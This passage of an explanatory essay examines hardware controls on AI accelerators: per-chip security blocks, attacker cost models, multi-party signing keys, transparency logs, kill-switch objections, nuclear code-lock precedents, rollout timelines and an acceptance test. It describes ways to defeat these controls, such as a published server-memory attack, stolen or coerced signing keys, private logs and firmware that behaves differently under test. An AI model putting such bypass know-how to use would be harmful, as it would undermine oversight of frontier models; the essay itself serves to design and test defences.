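Mistakes in silicon are also expensive to fix. Makers can patch some firmware, but a flaw in the circuits usually stays until someone replaces the chip. By the report's estimate, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Device security can improve, though. Hobbyists regularly unlocked iPhones in the early 2010s, but iPhones now resist publicly known methods unless their software is years out of date.

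Rohlf (2024), a security engineer sceptical of such controls, considers the iPhone a poor guide because far more is at stake with AI chips. He assumes that a motivated adversary will find any flaw that exists, and argues that a control on chips is worth having only if the cost of defeating it rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. A control would fail this test if one programming error opened every chip, but would meet it if attackers had to extract a unique key from each chip in a laboratory.

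The forum post on anti-tampering notes that a casing designed to destroy its chip during an attack could also be triggered by a fault, such as overheating when the air conditioning fails. A casing that tolerates heat gives attackers more room to experiment, but if overheating destroys the chips, attackers can sabotage the air conditioning until an executive gets tired of replacing the data centre and orders the protection removed. Even without sabotage, if each casing raised one false alarm per century, a site with 10,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

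Repairs raise a similar problem, because if the casing opens only for an authorised key, a fault in the part that checks the key locks everyone out. Another question in the post is how many chips anyone would risk building if testing had caught only 90% of the important bugs. The author expects states with easy access to the hardware to overcome these mechanisms without much trouble.

Petrie's design puts thousands of blocks on each chip, so an attacker has to succeed thousands of times per chip, whereas in most computer security one successful attack is enough. A commenter under the forum post arrived at nearly the same design, with "toll units" scattered around the chip, and admitted that there are many ways to defeat a single unit.

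This meets Rohlf's condition as long as the blocks don't share a flaw, so Petrie wants several designs on each chip. It does little about false alarms, because a faulty block can also stop legitimate work.

### What it costs to unlock ten thousand chips, or eight

A simple model shows whom the blocks would stop:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per chip × number of chips)

The fixed cost covers finding a method and setting up a laboratory, and the cost per chip covers applying the method. In the table, only the price of the DDRop device comes from a published source, and I assume one device per eight-chip server. The other amounts are guesses to show how the totals vary.

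| Attack | Fixed cost | Cost per chip | 10,000 chips | Eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack on server memory | none | $25 | $250,000 | $200 |
| Flaw shared by every chip | $10 million | $100 | $11 million | $10 million |
| One physical job per chip | $10 million | $20,000 | $210 million | $10.2 million |
| 10,000 blocks per chip, at $100 each | $50 million | $1 million | about $10 billion | $58 million |

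The blocks would stop the $1 billion project in Petrie's threat model, because it couldn't afford a tenth of the 10,000 chips it needs. But the same project could unlock eight chips and have over 90% of its money left. Doubling the number of blocks would add another $10 billion to the cost of 10,000 chips and only $8 million to the cost of eight.

The machine time needed also grows with the number of chips. If each block took an hour, one chip would take 417 days and 10,000 chips would take over 11,000 machine-years. Eight chips would take about nine machine-years, so nine machines could finish them in about a year.

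For a small deployment, nearly all the protection comes from the fixed cost. The engineer can't spend $10 million, so she can't develop a new attack. But a fixed cost has to be paid only once, often by someone else. The DDRop design and code are public, so the next attacker needs only the device and a few minutes with the server. A state's intelligence agency may already own the laboratory.

#### When an edit goes wrong

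The model leaves out Petrie's best argument, that an attempt to remove a block may ruin the chip. Suppose the attacker succeeds with 99.99% of blocks and any failure is fatal. The chance of getting through all 10,000 is then

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%

and she would need about 22 chips to end up with eight working ones. At a success rate of 99.9%, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive, and she would need more than 170,000. Blocks could therefore stop even a small deployment if the edits are unreliable enough. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for chips like these, and the answer changes completely between 99.9% and 99.99%.

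An attacker may not need the whole chip. A single conversation with Mistral Large 4 at 65 tokens per second uses less than 1% of the arithmetic capacity of whichever H100 is working on it. If unlocking a tenth of the chip's circuits were enough, she would face 1,000 blocks instead of 10,000, and at a 99.9% success rate per block, more than a third of her chips would survive. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to ensure that every path through the chip passes several blocks. To stop a small deployment, a designer should probably also concentrate blocks on the paths that all work has to use, such as the one to memory, so that no useful fraction of the chip runs without them.

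The attacker will also take the easiest route, so she has no reason to remove blocks if she can steal a signing key or run unencrypted weights on old chips without the check.

### Finding eight opened chips

If a company's leaders can afford to open eight chips, the remaining protection is the risk that someone notices. Random inspection works well when a company has opened many chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine the casings of 100. They are almost certain to find an opened chip if there are 1,000, but have about an 8% chance if there are eight. They would have to examine about a quarter of all the chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the eight.

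Constant reporting helps more. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signal that all is well, and that someone investigate whenever the signals stop. The signal has to depend on a key that tampering destroys, or the attacker could keep sending it. Since ordinary breakdowns also stop the signal, the company would have to hand over every broken chip with its casing intact. Otherwise eight opened chips could go unnoticed among the hundreds that fail in a normal year.

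The forum post describes this approach as more promising than making chips impossible to open. In a guarded or shared data centre, the casing only has to delay an attacker until someone responds, and staff can open it for repairs while others watch. That would suit a company that wants to stop its own engineers from tampering, because an engineer would have to get past colleagues who have good reason to report her. If the company's leaders open the chips, they control the guards and cameras, so the alarm has to reach someone outside the company.

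## Controlling the keys that sign licences, receipts and firmware

Someone who holds the right signing key can defeat the check without opening a casing. A chip accepts any message with a valid signature, even if the key was stolen or the chip maker signed under a secret government order. Five keys matter most.

| Key | Likely holder | What a thief, or a government that compels the holder, could do | If the holder loses it | What outsiders would notice |
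|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Chip maker | Sign firmware that skips the check | No more updates or repairs | Nothing, unless chips attest to their firmware |
| Licence | Regulator or maker | Issue unlimited licences, or withhold them | Chips stop as their licences expire | Refusals at once, extra licences perhaps never |
| Log | Log operator | Give receipts from a private log, if the chip doesn't ask for witnesses' signatures | Chips stop unless they accept another log | A split view, once someone compares root hashes |
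| Attestation root | Chip maker | Certify a fake chip, which could then obtain a model's weights | New chips can't prove that they are genuine | Probably nothing |
| Emergency override | Executives or a regulator | Run the model without a receipt | Nothing, until there is an emergency | Something only if chips record each use |

The maker certifies each chip's own attestation key with a key called the attestation root, so a thief who has the root can certify keys for any number of chips that don't exist.

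The engineer probably holds none of these keys, though she might administer a machine that signs with one. Her company's leaders may have easier access to them. Google, for instance, designs both AI accelerators and AI models, so if its chips required receipts, Google would own the firmware key for a check meant to restrain it.

Petrie treats deleting a licence key as an attack. Nobody can change the public key in his security blocks, so an attacker who destroyed every copy of the matching private key would permanently disable the chips. The damage from a theft would also be permanent, because nobody could make the chips reject licences signed with the stolen key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which protects against loss but gives a thief more copies to steal.

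### Requiring three signatures out of five

A chip can demand approval from several parties before it accepts new firmware. Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for this, in which an update needs valid signatures from k of n authorised signers. Suppose the five signers are the chip maker, two national regulators, a standards body and an auditing firm, and the chip needs three of them:

1. The chip computes the hash of the new firmware.
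2. It takes the first signature that came with the update and looks up the signer. If the signer isn't one of the five, the chip ignores the signature.
3. If it has already counted that signer, it ignores the signature too.
4. Otherwise it checks the signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and counts the signer if they match.
5. It moves on to the next signature. As soon as it has counted three signers, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it refuses.

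Suppose the engineer has bribed someone at the maker and stolen one regulator's key. She submits four signatures: two from the maker, one from the regulator and one from a key she made herself. The chip rejects the signatures because it counts only two signers, the maker and the regulator.

The signature algorithm checks only who signed. An old release with three genuine signatures would pass, so the chip still needs rollback protection. A test version that the signers approved for one laboratory would also run on every other chip, unless the file lists the chips it is for. NVIDIA accidentally released a driver without the mining limit, which suggests that this kind of mistake is realistic.

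Raising the number of signatures makes forgery harder and obstruction easier:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Keys a forger must control | Signers who can block everything by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so changing the threshold to raise one lowers the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number of votes a state needs to block a change by itself as n − k, but the correct number is n − k + 1. For example, if the threshold is three of five votes, a state with two votes cannot block a change, because the other three are enough to pass it.

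If each of five signers had a 5% chance of losing control of its key during the chips' lifetime, and these events were independent, the chance that at least three lost control would be about 0.12%. Independence is a weak assumption, because one flaw could compromise all five if they bought the same signing hardware, and a government could compel all the signers within its borders at once. Protection against a state therefore depends on how many separate jurisdictions the signers are in.

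Updates can also change the list of signers, which Petrie and Aarne consider useful. But three signers could then approve an update that removes the other two and lowers the threshold to one, so colluding once would give them permanent control. A designer could require all five signatures for changes to the list, but then losing one key would make the list impossible to change. For everyday changes, Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range.

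A company's leaders would hold at most one of the five keys, so they would need two outsiders to collude. A government that compels the maker also gets only one signature, provided that the maker can't bypass the three-signature threshold. On accelerators that start up with any firmware the maker has signed, the maker could replace the code that checks the threshold. The threshold therefore has to be built into circuits, or into a separate guarantee processor whose makers install the signers' public keys during assembly. An interlock on the only data path also avoids relying on the accelerator's own firmware.

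### Protecting each key

Each signer can keep its key in a hardware security module. An intruder in the signer's network can then use the module to sign things while she has access, but she can't copy the key out of it. The module doesn't stop the signer's leaders from ordering its operators to sign something, or a government from ordering the signer to do so, because they control the module legitimately.

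Petrie also proposes different licence keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into batches of 10,000, a thief with one key can unlock only 1% of them, and losing a key disables no more than that. Batches would hinder a smuggler who needs chips from many shipments, but they would hardly affect a secret deployment that needs only eight chips from one batch. Nor would they stop a government if the maker keeps all 100 keys in the same building.

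### Exposing secret signatures

Proving that a signer did not approve an update is much harder than proving that it did, which anyone can do by producing the signature. Petrie and Aarne think that proving no approval was given would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key, because any of them might have signed an update in private.

Aarne and Petrie describe how a signer could exploit this. In their example, several states agree on stricter rules and all sign the update. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old firmware's lifetime and keeps using the old rules in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a newer update exists.

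One remedy is to keep each signer's key inside its own guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time on everything it signs and would not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. If the signers also had to publish each signature, auditors could spot a gap in the serial numbers and ask for the missing signature.

Another remedy is to log firmware releases as well. The maker would enter every release in a public log, and the chip would load a release only with an inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures on the log's root. According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), governments that want access to personal devices, and well-funded criminals, might coerce or bribe vendors into signing compromised updates for particular users. If the devices check for witnesses' signatures, the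 vendor can't deliver such an update without promptly exposing it.

Logging every firmware release before any chip can load it is a good defence against a secret order to the maker. The government could still force the maker to sign a release, but the release would appear in the log. Outsiders would then have to work out what the firmware does, and they can learn almost nothing from a hash of proprietary code. As with the serving software that handles encrypted weights, they would need the source code and a reproducible build, and they could still miss a well-hidden bypass.

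Publication doesn't deter a government that doesn't mind being seen. It could openly compel the maker to sign altered firmware, load it and accept the protests. The chips would reject the firmware only if the government couldn't get enough signatures to meet the threshold, or if too few witnesses cooperated to form a quorum. Witnesses would also stop leaders who run the log from using its key to pass off a private version as the public one.

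A chip's owner may prefer to keep the old firmware, so the chip also needs a way to detect that it is out of date. Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum firmware version in each licence, and a chip with an older version would stop. A log receipt could carry the same number, so that a new minimum would take effect at the next request instead of the next licence renewal. But whoever sets the number could disable every chip by naming a version that nobody has released, so the number should need the same three signatures as the firmware.

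### A log that must accept and an issuer that may refuse

If a regulator is in a dispute with a company, it can let the company's licences expire, which stops the chips. A log operator can't do this if its rules require it to accept every well-formed entry. It can record that the company ran its newest model 40,000 times on Tuesday, and others can act on that record, but it can't forbid the runs.

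The power to refuse has legitimate uses. Aarne and Petrie discuss a state that claims to have lost some chips but may have moved them to a secret data centre. Other states could regain some confidence if the issuer verifiably stopped licensing those chips. A log that must accept every entry would keep issuing receipts for them. But if each entry had to name the chip, and chips refused receipts that named a different one, any use of the supposedly lost chips would appear in the log.

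The chip can't enforce the log operator's duty to accept entries. An operator that wants to shut out one customer can claim that its server is overloaded. It will also need rules for blocking floods of junk entries, and it can use any such rule as a pretext for refusing real ones. Companies could hide the requester's identity behind a hash, but the operator would usually still know which company had sent the entry.

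Using several logs would help more. The chip could accept a receipt from any one of, say, four logs in different countries, as long as the same group of witnesses had signed the log's root. A user would be shut out only if all four operators refused. A dishonest operator couldn't hide an entry, because it would still need the witnesses' signatures. The witnesses could block everyone by withholding their signatures, but they couldn't pick out a particular user's entries, because they receive only root hashes and consistency proofs. They could block a single country if each country used only its own log.

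### The kill-switch objection

In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, replied quickly to the reports by RAND and CNAS on licensing chips. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro gives the example of an Indian technology company that buys 10,000 accelerators from NVIDIA and resells them to a Chinese firm. NVIDIA or the US government could make the chips useless by withholding further licences. Castro worries that honest buyers, knowing this, would fear that Washington could shut down their computing clusters whenever it wished. He points out that American officials have had the same fear about Chinese-made cars and port cranes. He also expects the extra costs to push customers towards foreign competitors. He finds limits on communication between chips much less controversial.

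On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator that the company sold in China. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The quoted statement doesn't name the experts or describe any evidence. The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents.

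NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered within about a week, according to Thubron, in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*. The company's post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that its chips contain any such feature and argues that none should. Its main points are these:

- A built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to capture.
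- The US government has tried something similar. The Clipper Chip of 1993 offered strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.
- Features such as remotely wiping a lost phone are no precedent, because they are optional and the phone's owner controls them. A hardwired switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

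The first point is a strong objection to Petrie's design. If all his security blocks trust the same public key, the office that holds the private key replaces the chip as the single point of failure. Several designs with several keys would avoid this.

The comparison with the Clipper chip fits less well. That chip let a third party read people's messages, whereas nobody could read the engineer's questions from a log of hashes unless the company produced the text. The check also wouldn't have to be secret, while much of NVIDIA's post is about controls that work without the user's knowledge.

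NVIDIA already holds the central key that signs its firmware. But an owner can keep using old firmware indefinitely, so NVIDIA can't stop a working chip by refusing to sign something. A chip that needs a fresh licence or receipt stops if it doesn't get one, and this is the main change buyers would have to accept.

The strength of the objection depends on whom the chips are meant to restrain. If an AI company adopts receipt-gated chips to restrain its own administrators, it can choose the log, hold the override and abandon the scheme if it goes wrong, so the owner remains in control, as NVIDIA wants. If the chips must restrain the company's leaders or a state, an outsider must be able to stop the owner's hardware from running a model. Arranging the keys differently can divide that power among several parties but cannot remove it.

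TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. Chinese regulators asked whether it could act as a backdoor. By December 2026, however, amid investigations into chip smuggling, NVIDIA had said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A tool that reports a chip's location can't switch the chip off.

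### What multi-party designs offer in reply

Aarne and Petrie's main way to avoid central control is to share the power among several rivals. In their basic scheme, major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules, so none of them could impose a rule on the others. But the one least worried about AI then decides how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes longer as the technology changes.

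A vote by k of n states would be quicker, but some states could join together to outvote another. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly in one country. They expect powerful states to insist on a veto for this reason, although some might accept a vote if they couldn't predict who would be outvoted.

A veto is dangerous because each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, to make everyone update. If an approver refuses to sign the next version, all the chips lock, so it can demand concessions. The worst case is a state that has secretly found a way round the check on its own chips, because its refusal would disable only everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can keep the chips running, but they can also combine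 to demand concessions from the third. If one signature is enough, no approver can block an extension, but it becomes easy to sign one secretly.

For licences they reverse the threshold, so that a chip would run with a licence from any one of several major states. All of those states would have to agree to withhold licences before anyone's chips stopped. A state outside the group would have some protection in a quarrel with Washington if Beijing, say, was willing to license its chips. But by the arithmetic above, one stolen key or one compliant key holder would be enough to license a chip without limit. The arrangement suits licences that guard against political exclusion much better than licences meant to stop cheating.

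Aarne and Petrie also consider guaranteeing a baseline of computing that nobody could ever revoke, which they compare to a bill of rights. One version would allow any computation on a sufficiently small cluster. That would be a serious loophole for receipt-gated chips, because eight accelerators can run a frontier model. The other version would permanently approve particular workloads, such as answering requests with models that the authorities have found to be safe. This is compatible with receipts and would keep a hospital's approved model running through a dispute between governments. However, nobody could fix a flaw in the permanent rules, and Aarne and Petrie think early hardware couldn't support this version.

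These replies come from people who want the hardware built, and nobody has tested them with rival governments. They answer the objection that one country would control the switch, but they don't help a buyer who would prefer no switch at all.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have already built hardware that its custodians can't use on their own. In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them loaded on allied aircraft with foreign pilots. On one runway, inspectors found that the only sign of US control was one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The United States responded with the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code.

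In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered such locks to be fitted to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, lists four aims for the locks, from easiest to hardest: to stop one deranged individual, to satisfy the legal requirement of US control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and to keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter the forces holding the weapons from unauthorised use. It couldn't fully achieve the last aim until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

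His list covers nearly the same range of adversaries that an AI chip faces, from an employee to a state with the hardware in its laboratory, and the difficulty rises in the same way. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass, and it then had to go back to the factory.

According to the memo, commanders could keep the codes at any level of command and, in an emergency, release them to the American officer in charge of the weapon, which would restore the old state of readiness. An emergency override for AI chips raises the same question of who should hold the code, because giving it to more junior people makes the lock less strict.

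Part of the military resisted Kennedy's order to put locks on nuclear weapons in Europe. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of the resistance to senior generals who distrusted Kennedy and thought the order showed that he distrusted them. The order was mainly about host countries and bases that Soviet-bloc troops might overrun. In a better-known story, the Air Force feared that it wouldn't get the codes for its Minuteman missiles in time, so it set them to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied ever using that code to enable a missile, and Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, adds that the story confuses permissive action links with other systems for controlling the use of weapons. The story is therefore poor evidence about the locks in Europe, but the motive it describes is plausible, and an AI company whose chips stop whenever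 a log fails would have the same motive to weaken its locks.

Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, differ from these chips in several ways. A link needs a code perhaps once, if ever, and a person decides whether to send it, whereas a busy AI server would need a receipt every second or so, issued by a machine. The link works like a licence and leaves no public record. Guards also watch the weapon day and night, and nobody can copy it over a network, but leaked model weights will run on chips that have no lock.

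The largest difference is whom the locks restrain. The American government locked its weapons so that its soldiers and allies could not use them without codes that it held. This is a precedent for a company restraining its engineers, but not for restraining its leaders, because no outsider held a code that the president needed.

Ukraine is a closer comparison for hardware that binds a state. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its soil that depended on codes and command systems in Russia. It agreed in 1994 to give them up, so the locks didn't have to withstand years of work by a government determined to open them. Pakistan's case is closer to China's complaint about the H20. When the United States considered sharing its lock technology to protect Pakistan's arsenal, Pakistani officials worried that the locks would contain a hidden switch for the Americans. The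 two countries settled on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training.

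## Introducing the chips and testing that the check works

Accelerators already sold will keep running models after the first receipt-gated chip goes on sale. If the engineer has an unencrypted copy of the newest model, she can run it on any of these older chips without leaving an entry in the log. Accelerators are much harder to track than the nuclear weapons in Europe were when Kennedy ordered locks for them, because his government knew how many weapons there were and which bases held them.

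### How long the older chips last

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it, counting from the day the maker starts work. The estimate has two parts:

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Replacing the older generation | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
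| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The replacement time comes from figures that the research institute Epoch AI collected on NVIDIA's chips. The one-year redesign time is a rough guess and looks optimistic, since Petrie and Aarne also mention reports that a major redesign takes three years. A three-year redesign would bring the total to 5.7 to 6.9 years. If a maker started in January 2027, its new chips would then displace the older ones between late 2032 and late 2033.

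Ansari uses the CNAS estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development plus another 4 years for widespread deployment, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates aren't independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both.

Even 8 years may be too short for a check on secret deployments. The flexHEG estimate counts an older chip as displaced once it is no longer useful for frontier development, but it can still run a finished model, and the engineer needs only one server of such chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, the old ones supply only 1% of its computing power, and each old chip does a tenth of the work of a new one. The company then still has about 9,000 old chips, enough for over 1,100 servers.

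The estimate also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the recent pace. If purchases slowed, the old chips would matter for longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted their hardware ready by 2027 because companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and may still use the machines in them for AI development after that. No receipt-gated chip is on sale, so the data centres now under construction will open without the check.

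A company can shorten the wait by scrapping its old chips, or by keeping them for released models and giving the newest model's key only to servers with the check. Neither measure helps if someone has already copied the weights.

### Retrofits, firmware and other makers

There are faster ways to introduce the check, but they give up some security:

| Where the check goes | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
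|---|---|---|
| In the accelerator's chip or circuit board | The accelerator's maker | Can't reach chips already sold |
| In a part added to existing servers | Makers of the added part | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| In firmware | Whoever signs that component's firmware | Depends on the security hardware already there |
| In software on the host | Nobody outside the company | Administrators can replace it, unless a TEE and a key server stop them |

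A retrofitted guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot. Petrie and Aarne point out that the trays in one of NVIDIA's large systems have eight slots for storage drives, and some may be free. A processor there can take measurements, but it can't hold back a request that travels by another route. A guarantee processor could also replace the network card or the management controller, a small computer that monitors the server's hardware.

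Retrofitting also gives outsiders a chance to interfere between the factory and the data centre. A check built into the chip is harder to leave out, because the factory prints it with the rest of the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to combine firmware licences with audits that could start on existing chips. The issuer would renew a company's licence only after auditors had received evidence that the company was following the rules. In a logging scheme, that evidence could be a complete log for the previous month. The engineer could still ask her secret question during the month, but the company would have a strong reason to find out why its records were inconsistent.

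Chips from makers outside the scheme pose the same problem as old chips, except that their number may grow. A company that wants to restrain its own staff can refuse to buy them, but a treaty can't rely on such refusals because a state may make its own chips. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of China's progress. According to one, its chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, while according to another, some of its domestic chips are close to recent Western designs.

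For now, the few companies that can make the most advanced chips have most of the leverage, mainly TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the years needed to develop and deploy the controls.

### How ready the parts are

In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. His four grades are "currently deployable" (a working prototype or product exists), "near-term" (only engineering remains), "requires R&D" (the idea is plausible but has no working prototype) and "speculative" (there is no clear way to build it). None of the 20 is a chip that waits for a log receipt, but several are parts that such a chip, or the system around it, would need.

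| Part | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Attestation using commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Several parties jointly approving a training run | Speculative |

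Ansari rates one form of licensing, requiring companies to report large training runs, as deployable because governments can already do this. He rates the other form, chips that refuse to work without a licence, as requiring R&D.

He took the more cautious rating where his sources disagreed. He could judge only published work, so a chipmaker may have made more progress in private.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can stay as small as 40,000 transistors, because the published design leaves out the circuits that smartcards and payment terminals need to hide their power use and detect disturbances. This probably doesn't rule out the design. If the extra circuits quadrupled the size of a block that had already grown to 80,000 transistors to check receipts, 10,000 blocks would take up 4% of an H100's transistors. Buyers might notice that. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would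 ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if their leaders were committed to the idea.

### Law and company programmes in December 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on the location of some AI chips, rather than on whether their use was logged. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that three bills had cleared the last hurdle to joining the annual defence bill. Congress hadn't yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

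- The **Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China and some other countries for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese firms from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- The **Match Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

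The first, the Chip Security Act, is the closest to a receipt check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism, which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Rehman objects that a company could move incriminating chips out of the building before an expected inspection. The quoted rule covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it wouldn't apply to the engineer's server if her company is in California.

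The argument over this bill is also a reason to be wary of claims that a check is technically impossible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could do the tracking. He says they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

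NVIDIA already has a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose whether to install when NVIDIA described it in 2025. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for export audits. The service covers more than 100,000 accelerators. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

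A small program on each server sends readings such as power use, temperature, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. Once a day, or on request, the service also uses attestation to check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. According to NVIDIA, this check works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The software only monitors, and TechSpot reports that it can't disable a chip, in keeping with NVIDIA's objection to kill switches.

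Neither the reported provisions of the three bills nor NVIDIA's description of its service requires a record of what anyone asked a model. A regulator could learn that the engineer's server was in the right building and ran hot all night, but would still know nothing about the 10,000 documents.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on a receipt-gated chip, a company or regulator would want an independent reviewer to test it. There appears to be no published standard for this, so the pass marks below are suggestions. They assume the chip requires four out of five witnesses.

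| Test | What the reviewer does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without receipts | Sends 300,000 requests with missing, altered or mismatched receipts, and a valid request after every 50 | No output from the bad requests, and answers to at least 99.9% of the valid ones |
| Replayed receipts | Reuses old receipts 10,000 times, including after restarts and power cuts and on other servers | No output from a used receipt |
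| Forged private log | Makes a private copy of the log, with the log's real key and two cooperating witnesses | The chip refuses, or the public log stops and auditors learn of it within an hour |
| Log outage | Disconnects the log for an hour on a working day without warning the operators | No new answers beyond any emergency allowance, exempt jobs continue, and service returns within ten minutes of reconnection |
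| Tear-down | Takes 30 chips at random from working servers and compares their circuits with the published design | All 30 match |
| Outside red team | Gives hired attackers six months, administrator rights on a server and 20 chips to open | No unlogged answer without physical access, and no physical method that could open eight chips for under $10 million |

#### Requests and replays

The valid requests in the first test matter because a broken chip that refused everything would otherwise pass. The number 300,000 comes from a standard calculation. If the chip wrongly answered a fraction p of bad requests, the chance of seeing no wrong answer would be

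(1 − p)^300,000

and this falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 100,000. A clean result therefore gives the reviewer reasonable confidence that the true rate is lower than that.

But a rate of 1 in 100,000 isn't low enough if attempts are unlimited. At a tenth of a second per refusal, the engineer could make 100,000 attempts in under three hours. The chip should lock after 50 refusals in a row until it receives a valid receipt. Those 100,000 attempts would then leave about 2,000 entries in the log, which an auditor should find odd.

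The bad requests should include frontier models disguised as exempt work, since a wrong classification would let them through. In the replay test, the reviewer also has to time some of the power cuts to fall after the chip accepts a receipt but before it discards the nonce. That gap may last a millisecond, so random cuts would almost always miss it.

Repeated trials are much better at finding accidental faults than faults built in on purpose. Volkswagen's cars could detect an emissions test and limit their emissions until it ended, and firmware could likewise enforce the logging check only while being tested. The reviewer should therefore choose servers that are already in use, send requests that look like ordinary traffic, and confirm that the firmware is the version in the public release log.

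#### The log

With a threshold of four signatures, three dishonest witnesses can hide a private log, and the reviewer should report that as the design's limit. If only two are dishonest, the operator would have to trick two honest witnesses into signing the private log, and those two would then refuse to sign the public version. The engineer might get one secret answer, but the public log would stop, and so would every chip that relied on it.

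The outage test shows how staff respond as well as whether the hardware works. An hour without the newest model could be expensive, so someone may use the emergency override. The reviewer should count every use and check that each later appears in the log. If managers allow the test only at a quiet time, such as a Sunday, they probably expect to override the check when the company is busy.

#### Tear-downs and red teams

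Opening 30 chips would cost about $900,000 in hardware at $30,000 each. If one chip in ten differed from the published design, opening 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that did. The test works well against a weakness planted at the factory, because the weakness would probably be in every chip. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state, since editing chips one by one takes too much work to do on a large scale.

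The same test is nearly useless for finding eight secretly altered chips among 10,000, because the reviewer would need to open a quarter of them, destroying $75 million of hardware. She needs seals, cameras and regular signals from the chips instead. Ansari describes a four-level framework for auditing AI whose top level includes tear-downs and inspections at short notice. The researchers who proposed the framework said that neither the technology nor the organisations were ready for that level.

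The $10 million mark for the red team is hard to verify. A team that spends $2 million and fails shows only that $2 million wasn't enough for that team. An unclaimed public reward of $10 million for finding a flaw would be better evidence, although a government might pay more for the same flaw and keep it secret.

The first four tests can run automatically on every new firmware release. Each production batch needs tear-downs, and the red team should return at least once a year, or sooner if someone publishes a new attack on similar hardware.

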